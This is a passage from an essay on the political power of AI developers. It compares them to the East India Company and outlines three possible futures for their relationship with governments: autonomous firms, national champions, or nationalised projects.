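The takeover began with a financial crisis in 1772. In 1773, in return for a loan, the company had to recognise the British state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company*. That year's Regulating Act also created a governor-general with a council. According to its preamble, in Fordham University's *An Act For Establishing Certain Regulations*, the powers in the charters had not been enough to prevent abuses. In 1784 Parliament added a Board of Control, whose six government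 appointees supervised and directed the company's policies.

Shareholders still owned the company, but it was losing its independence. UK Parliament's *East India Company and Raj 1785-1858* describes how Parliament renewed the charter for only 20 years at a time and removed more of the company's privileges at each renewal. The charter of 1813 asserted the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over all the company's territories, and in 1833 the company lost its last trading monopoly. After the Indian uprising of 1857, the Crown took over the company's government and armed forces. Parliament dissolved the company in 1874.

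#### Where the comparison fails

The East India Company received its sovereign powers from a government, and AI developers have received none. Blumlo's *Review of Outsourcing Empire* explains that Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman's book describes such companies as hybrids that rulers created before Europeans drew a clear line between public and private power. Once that line existed, critics demanded that the state take back the powers of war and government. A review of the same book in Connections, a history journal, adds that when European states used chartered companies again in the late 19th century, they would not share those powers, and the companies were weak. The United States is similarly cautious in its hacking programme of August 2026, which requires officials to approve each operation.

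Distance also helped the East India Company. Letters between Calcutta and London took months, so company officials could start a war before the government heard of the quarrel. Washington can reach an AI developer's executives within minutes. Anthropic obeyed the June order overnight, whereas company rule lasted 85 years after the British state's first serious intervention.

*The Invisible Charter* is more persuasive when it argues that states depend on AI developers than when it argues that developers govern. A ministry that has built its services around one American model may find it very hard to refuse new terms. But it can keep a Chinese open model in reserve, whereas an Indian peasant under the East India Company could not choose another tax collector. The British government's takeover of the company is the episode most relevant to AI. It started when the company needed money and proceeded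 for decades through supervision, without a change of owner.

### Three possible futures

The theories point to three ways the relationship between AI developers and their governments could develop. Different parts of the industry could go different ways.

#### Autonomous firms

Quasi-sovereign AI developers would make their own decisions about military use, foreign customers and new models, and governments would have to bargain with them. Bremmer's three scenarios in 2021 included versions of this future, in which technology companies displaced states as the leading powers in the digital world or beyond it. Segal treats it as a danger that would follow if a company built superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field). Such a company could launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons to seize power. Neither writer presents this future as the most likely one.

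Openly disobeying its government and succeeding would be the sign that an AI developer is becoming quasi-sovereign. Anthropic would have passed the hardest of the four tests if it had kept serving foreign customers from data centres abroad after the June order and the American government had been unable to stop it. Winning in court would not be enough, because a company that sues its government is asking another branch of the state to protect it.

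#### National champions

Developers could instead remain private while working ever more closely with their home states. Bremmer's 2025 article and Weymouth's techno-blocs both suggest this outcome. The Cairo Review calls it "soft nationalization" and describes it as the most likely course in the United States. It compares the result to the defence industry, with private owners, secret work, security clearances and priority for the government in a crisis.

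According to the article, the government's control will grow in stages. Officials will first want tests and reports that show what companies are building, then a say in who may use the most dangerous abilities. Later they will bring developers into classified projects and direct some of the developers' computing power. Parts of each stage already exist. The executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day channel for government access before release, and several AI executives reportedly believe officials now expect them to use it. The June export controls went further because they determined who could use a finished model. American intelligence agencies already run frontier models on secret systems.

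The sign of a national champion is that its foreign customers' access improves or worsens with their governments' relations with Washington, even when they have paid their bills and followed the rules. The company in turn gets government help with chips, electricity and permits. The drawback for Washington is that customers who fear another sudden shutdown have a reason to choose Chinese open models. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing will keep steering its own developers without seizing them, partly because a takeover could drive away the researchers it needs.

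#### Nationalised projects

A government could also take over the development of frontier AI. In 2019 Eichensehr thought that Western technology companies that challenged their governments risked regulation but not nationalisation. That now looks less certain. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some form of project to build superhuman AI, which companies might join as contractors. According to the Cairo Review, a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence.

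The Cairo Review expects a formal takeover only in a crisis. It names four developments that could push Washington towards one: a model with alarming new abilities, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on a private model, or a Chinese breakthrough. A takeover would also raise hard questions about compensation and constitutional rights, which is one reason for a government to treat it as a last resort.

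Schneier on Security describes a different route, closer to that of the East India Company. It argues that if investors abandon OpenAI and Anthropic, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. It does not predict that this will happen, but a company that needs a rescue has little power to refuse conditions, and shareholders would object less if their shares had already lost most of their value.

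The government would control an AI developer if it held the model weights and decided what the researchers trained next, even against the owners' wishes. Public ownership of some shares would be a misleading sign of control. President Trump showed interest in stakes in AI developers in June 2026, but his administration had already taken one in the chipmaker Intel, which still runs its own business. Compulsory testing before release would not be enough to show control either, since drug companies need official approval before they can sell a medicine and they remain private businesses.
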